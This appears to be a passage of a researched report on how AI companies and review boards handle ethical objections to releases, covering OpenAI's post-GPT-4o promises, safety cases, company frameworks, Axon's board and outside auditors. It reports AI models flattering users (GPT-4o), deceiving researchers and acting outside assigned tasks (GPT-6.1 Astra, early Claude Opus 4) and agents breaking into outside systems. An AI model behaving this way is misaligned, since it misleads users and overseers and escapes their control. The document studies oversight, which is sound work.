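Lead researchers from 23 of the 35 seed-grant projects answered a survey about the review. Of those who responded, 58 percent said it had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. If the review influenced none of the other 12 projects, the share across all 35 would be about 38 percent, and if it influenced all of them, about 72 percent. Respondents may also have exaggerated the review's influence because the colleagues who ran it had helped to release their funding. Some had applied partly because they liked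 the idea of the review, and Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group of similar projects without it.

This first-year study appears to remain the most complete evaluation of the ESR. In a better evaluation, outsiders would compare the plans from before and after review without knowing which was which, and check a few years later whether researchers had kept their promises. The ESR plans to examine projects each year when researchers report on their grants, which would help.

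AI conferences review ethics much later, when researchers submit finished papers. By then, the researchers have already collected their data and trained their models, so a reviewer can still ask for a warning or a missing explanation, but it is too late to ask for a different experiment. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that in 2021 the NeurIPS conference conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds, and that in 2023 ICLR, another large conference, screened 190 flagged papers.

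### Which features seem to matter

| | IRB | FDA committee | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | Can refuse | Advice only | Funding waits, but funder decides |
| Timing | Before research on people | After trials, before approval | Before funding |
| Independence | Mostly insiders, at least one outsider | Mostly outsiders, chosen by government | Professors at the same university |
| Reasons | In writing for a refusal | Public discussion | Written comments to applicants |
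| Does an objection need a number? | No | Often, since most concern trial data | No |

The best-supported conclusion is that reviewers can make objections count without quantifying them. IRBs routinely obtain changes to consent forms, and the ESR obtained commitments about teachers and privacy, although nobody had quantified those concerns. Both can hold up a project until the researchers respond, which ethics staff at technology companies usually could not do. There is no direct comparison of the same objections with and without a required wait, but the wait probably explains why busy teams answered the ESR's panel.

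A veto may be less important. The ESR got responses without one, and the FDA mostly follows the recommendations of committees that can only advise. But neither case shows what happens when an organization badly wants to proceed, and the aducanumab approval suggests that advice alone can fail under those conditions. A company that wants ethical objections to hold up under strong commercial pressure probably needs to give someone the power to block a project.

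The value of early review is also only plausible. Changing a plan is cheaper than changing a product, but none of these studies compared early and late review of similar projects. The evidence on independence is even weaker, and appointing outsiders does not guarantee that an organization will learn from them. Outside and nonscientist members of IRBs at academic health centers have reported feeling unprepared and disrespected, while nonscientists on boards at the National Institutes of Health said that colleagues listened to them.

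### Consumer subject review boards

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a similar system for companies in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (September 2013), nine months before the Facebook emotional contagion study appeared. He called it a thought experiment. The Common Rule generally doesn't bind private companies, so he suggested that they set up their own boards, modeled on IRBs.

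He had some reason to think that a procedure could help even if it rarely blocked anything. He cited research by Peter Swire on a much-criticized law requiring financial companies to disclose their privacy practices. The disclosures did little to inform customers, but companies had to review how they used data to write them.

After the outcry over Facebook's study, Calo said the company would have fared better with an ethics board because it would have had established criteria and a record of when and why it approved the work (quoted in Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*). Both would have helped outsiders judge the decision. But a board might still have approved the experiment, and a company could use the record mainly to defend itself.

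The idea attracted attention for a few years. Supporters recommended it during a White House review of big data (Stanford CIS, *How To Solve the President's Big Data Challenge*). Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule* describes a 2015 paper that developed it further. In December 2015, Calo gave the keynote at a workshop with more than 60 academics and industry researchers (Gray 2015, *Beyond IRBs*).

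The Obama administration came closest to writing review boards for companies into law with its 2015 draft of a consumer privacy bill. The bill would have let companies use personal data in unexpected ways, without giving people the usual control over it, if a privacy review board approved by the Federal Trade Commission found that the likely benefits outweighed the privacy risks. A board could have dealt with many objections about harm under that test, but the test would also have let a company replace its customers' consent with the board's judgment. Congress never passed the bill, and companies remained free to decide whether to have a board, whom to put on it and whether to follow its advice.

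## Release reviews at AI companies

AI companies now have far more rules about releases than Facebook had in 2014. A California law and the European Union's code of practice call for the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But for most other ethical concerns, each company still decides who can object to a release and whether an objection can stop it.

### OpenAI's promise to act on qualitative signals

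In May 2025, days after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, OpenAI promised to block launches on the basis of proxy measurements or "qualitative signals", even if A/B tests and other metrics were favorable. The promise covered hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, reliability and personality. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track overall progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch.

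The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that he was "pretty stunned" to learn that such concerns could not already stop a release. He wanted OpenAI to review all its procedures to find which other tests managers were likely to disregard. Such a review would be useful because a test offers no protection if managers can ignore a bad result.

The promise is vague. OpenAI also said it would approve a model's behavior before each launch by "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals", but the executives who launched the flattering update could claim to have done that, since they heard the testers' doubts and gave more weight to the A/B test. OpenAI did not say how many testers have to object, how sure they have to be, or who can overrule them. The company may rarely release anything if one tester's unease is enough to block a launch, but little has changed if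 a manager decides case by case how seriously to take it.

### What happened after the promise

OpenAI did test for sycophancy before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, which was the part of its promise that was easiest to check. The *GPT-5 system card*, the technical document that accompanied the model, reported significant progress in "minimizing sycophancy". On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-5's main chat model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so the result has some of the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings.

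In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests, so it now measures what had been a qualitative objection. Such tests are a good way to keep known problems from returning, but a tester who thinks a future model seems "off" will probably be worried about something nobody has a test for yet.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to holding back a model for its behavior. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release the model because of safety concerns. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI had planned an October launch and expected the model to work much better without human help than GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, it failed to follow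 instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

OpenAI therefore gave up a more capable model because of behavior its 2025 promise covered. But it's unclear from the public accounts whether researchers had measured the deception or just noticed it while working with the model. OpenAI also had unusual reason to be careful because its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer. So although the case is good evidence that bad behavior can stop a launch, it only weakly supports the idea that a tester's hunch can.

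The day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, however, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

No public record shows OpenAI stopping a release with good metrics solely because testers disliked what they saw. It may have happened without being reported, since a company has little reason to announce that it delayed an update by two weeks.

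### Safety cases and OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test.

The new approach relies on safety cases, which are structured written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation,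 because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behavior.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, with a review before it moves from one to the next:

1. During research, the model trains in an isolated environment with no live internet access. OpenAI can halt its output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.
2. Before employees use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend. Staff then monitor it closely.
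3. Before the public uses it, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and against misbehavior on a large scale.

The review before employees use the model matters because it comes well before a launch date, when the company would give up much less by acting on an objection. By contrast, the testers of the flattering GPT-4o update raised their doubts when the model was nearly ready and the A/B test had already gone well.

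A safety case also changes the burden of proof. On the Challenger call, Thiokol's engineers had to show that the seals would fail. If the company had needed an approved safety case, someone would have had to argue in writing that the seals would hold at 26 degrees, and Boisjoly could have objected, without citing a number, that nobody had tested a real joint that cold. Similarly, a tester at OpenAI could object that flattery is missing from a safety case without knowing how much the model flatters people.

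A safety case works only if a reviewer is free to reject its argument. The people who write it usually want the release to go ahead, and they may know the model much better than the reviewers do. They also choose which dangers to discuss. A long, well-written document could make a manager more confident without reducing the risk.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group is much like the FDA's advisory committees, except that its members work for the company they advise.

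OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers severe risks, such as the chance that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. OpenAI sorts these risks into four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and under what conditions the risk might become unacceptable.

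OpenAI uses test scores as proxies for danger but makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. As a precaution, it has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed one, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.

The process is clearest for measurable capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The rules then required stronger safeguards, without anyone having to persuade an executive that the danger was serious.

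An objection like the one to the GPT-4o update would fare worse. The framework does not mention sycophancy or personality. Its nearest category is harmful manipulation, with election interference and other influence campaigns as examples. OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory and thinks monitoring after deployment may work better than testing before it. That order makes sense for a propaganda campaign, which can't exist before the product does, but a tester who warned that a chatbot would make lonely people dependent on it would have to wait until after release to learn whether it did.

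### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's main rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, but a release can be a bad idea without breaching it.

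In exchange for its looser commitment, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining its reasoning about the dangers of its models. In some circumstances, outside reviewers with access to a nearly complete version of the report must publish their own assessment. Publishing these reasons meets one of Daniels and Sabin's conditions for a fair procedure, but nobody outside Anthropic can make it change a decision.

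Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and manipulation. When a model reaches one, Google prepares a safety case and makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. More ordinary concerns go to executives who review test results and safeguards before a launch. Neither process gives employees a published way to appeal. The Pentagon contract that Alex Turner opposed raised the question of who should use Google's AI and for what, which capability levels don't address.

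Google has stopped projects on ethical grounds even when no harm had been measured. Reuters reported in 2021 that an internal committee had turned down a financial company that wanted to use AI to help decide who should get loans, because the system might repeat biases about race and gender. Google also blocked new features for analyzing emotions, fearing that the features would be culturally insensitive.

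Microsoft's review of "sensitive uses" is the best suited to objections that haven't been measured. Since 2019, employees have had to report a planned use of AI if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The company's Office of Responsible AI then sets requirements for the project, and the hardest cases go to more senior people. A team can start a review by describing what could go wrong, without a test score. An employee worried about emotional dependence could cite psychological injury, and the hospital nurse could at least argue that using the letters violated patients' right to privacy.

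The table compares the four companies' published rules, which may leave out internal practices.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can object | Staff, advisory group, invited experts | Staff, some outside reviewers | Internal reviewers | Project teams, who must report sensitive uses |
| Who decides | Leadership | Chief executive and scaling officer | Governance body or executives | Office of Responsible AI |
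| If a dispute continues | Leadership can overrule advisers | The same two executives decide | Release waits if the safety case is inadequate | Senior staff take over |
| Written reasons | Yes, for severe risks | Yes, in Risk Reports | Yes, in safety cases | Requirements for each project |
| What outsiders see | System cards, summaries | Risk Reports with some parts removed | Model cards, some reports | Yearly totals and a few examples |

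Executives make the final decision at all four companies. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the most demanding written rules concern catastrophes, and it is less clear how an objection about flattery, consent or dependence would be handled. Microsoft's process covers a broader range of concerns, but outsiders learn little about it. The company had received more than 900 submissions by the end of 2023, but that figure doesn't show how many projects the reviewers refused or how much they changed the others.

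### Axon's ethics board

The best-documented test of an outside ethics board at a technology company took place at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, and concerned a weapon. In 2018, Axon set up a board of outside experts on AI and policing that could advise the company but not stop it.

At first Axon took its board's advice. In 2019, the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for some groups of people, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

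In 2022, Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers. Police would use the drones only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun, so a drone could save a life. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. About three weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to develop Taser drones that could be stationed in schools. The board had not reviewed that plan, and its members had urged Axon not to announce it.

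Smith paused the project within days as criticism spread, but nine board members still resigned. Only eight had voted against the police trial, so at least one of the nine had not opposed it. That member must have cared about how Axon treated the board, the move into schools, or both. Ryan Calo, who had proposed ethics boards for companies nine years earlier, was among those who resigned.

Children were dying, and Smith made a serious argument that a company with relevant technology should offer ideas quickly and in public. The board's objections were mostly predictions. Members feared that armed drones would lead police to use force more often and bring more surveillance into schools. Nobody had data on either effect, or on Smith's claim that a drone could stop a gunman in time.

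The board's vote did not stop Smith from announcing a more ambitious version of the idea. The public reaction seems to have stopped him from going ahead, and the board contributed to that reaction by publishing its disagreement. An adviser can gain power by threatening to resign in public, but the threat works only once. Axon later set up a different advisory council. Even the board's early success did not last, as police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition in December 2025.

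### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that this version deceived people to pursue its goals more often than other models Apollo had studied, and advised Anthropic not to release it, even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further, released a later version and published Apollo's advice in the system card.

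Apollo had some advantages over Axon's board. It objected to one version of a product that Anthropic was still changing, so the company could respond to the criticism without giving up the launch. Apollo also had test results, which makes this a weaker example of a qualitative objection. Its advice concerned the early version, so readers can't infer from it whether Apollo would have approved the version Anthropic sold.

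### Outside assessors and auditors

OpenAI expanded evaluators' access in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work on site to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover disputes between the assessors and OpenAI, conflicts of interest, discussions with employees and the publication of findings. Access to employees could be especially valuable. If the assessors had been there in April 2025, someone on the Model Behavior team might have told them directly that the new GPT-4o was sycophantic.

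On September 29, 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company will adopt internal controls and work with an independent auditor who assesses whether the controls are working. A committee of each company's board will review the auditor's reports.

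*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies set a deadline of December 31 for each to hire an auditor and form a safety monitoring team. Minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are due a month later, when the companies also aim to hold their first board reviews. The auditors will therefore start work before the standards they are supposed to check are in place, and they have no deadline for finishing.

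An auditor of this kind checks whether a company follows its own rules. If OpenAI's rules required a written answer to every tester's objection, an auditor could pick 50 objections and count how many had received one. But the accord doesn't require auditors to decide whether a model should be released, whether a company was right to reject an objection, or whether it should sell AI to an army. A company whose rules didn't cover emotional dependence could pass even a perfect audit and release a product that caused a lot of it.

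The arrangement also lets companies choose who inspects them, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives a reason to worry about that. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported pollution just within the legal limit when it was really above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

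Pollution is easier to measure than the quality of a safety review, so a second inspector could catch a false report more easily in Gujarat than at an AI company. If anything, this makes it more important that AI companies not choose and pay their own reviewers. OpenAI has backed a California bill on standards for AI auditors, which could help if the standards cover who chooses and pays the auditors.

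### The price of a veto

Giving more people the power to stop a release blocks more harmful releases but also more sound ones. Suppose five experts at a software company review each update, and each flags 60 percent of harmful updates and 10 percent of sound ones. If their mistakes are independent, the shares of harmful and sound updates blocked depend heavily on how many flags it takes to block a release.

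| Flags needed | Harmful updates blocked | Sound updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.9% |

If any one expert can block a release, the company loses four in ten of its good updates. If blocking requires two experts, the company still catches nine in ten of the harmful updates, with far fewer false alarms. Real experts have similar training and talk to each other, so their mistakes will overlap and the two-expert rule will work slightly less well. The rule can also fail when only one reviewer knows the subject. For example, a panel's only psychologist may be the only person able to see that a filter will harm people with eating disorders.

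One solution is to let a single objection cause a short delay but require more support for a long one. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o on a few hundred bad business plans in a day or two. If the testers had been wrong, users would hardly have noticed the wait. Deciding not to launch adult mode, by contrast, restricted what adults could do for as long as the decision stood.

A reviewer with a veto also has a reason to overuse it, because people will blame the reviewer for approving a harmful product, but few will learn that a useful one was blocked. Schneider made the same complaint about IRBs. A company can reduce the problem by requiring the reviewer to explain the block in writing and state what evidence would lift it. It can also let the product team appeal to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. Someone who objects on principle may answer that no evidence would be enough. In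 that case, the company should decide openly whether it accepts the principle instead of commissioning another study.

The opposite danger is that a review becomes a formality, which can happen even when the testing is thorough if the company has already decided what to do with the result. In 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the schedule had been stressful for staff.

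Sometimes a company skips the review. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In 2022, without the board's approval, Microsoft tested a version of Bing with the unreleased GPT-4 on some users in India. When The New York Times reported this in 2024, Microsoft first disputed it and then confirmed it.

An outsider can't tell from approval rates alone whether a review works or is a formality. Reviewers may approve everything because they are timid, or because teams have learned to fix problems before anyone objects. The outsider would also need to know how many releases drew objections, what changed as a result and how the disputed releases turned out. None of the four companies regularly publishes this information.
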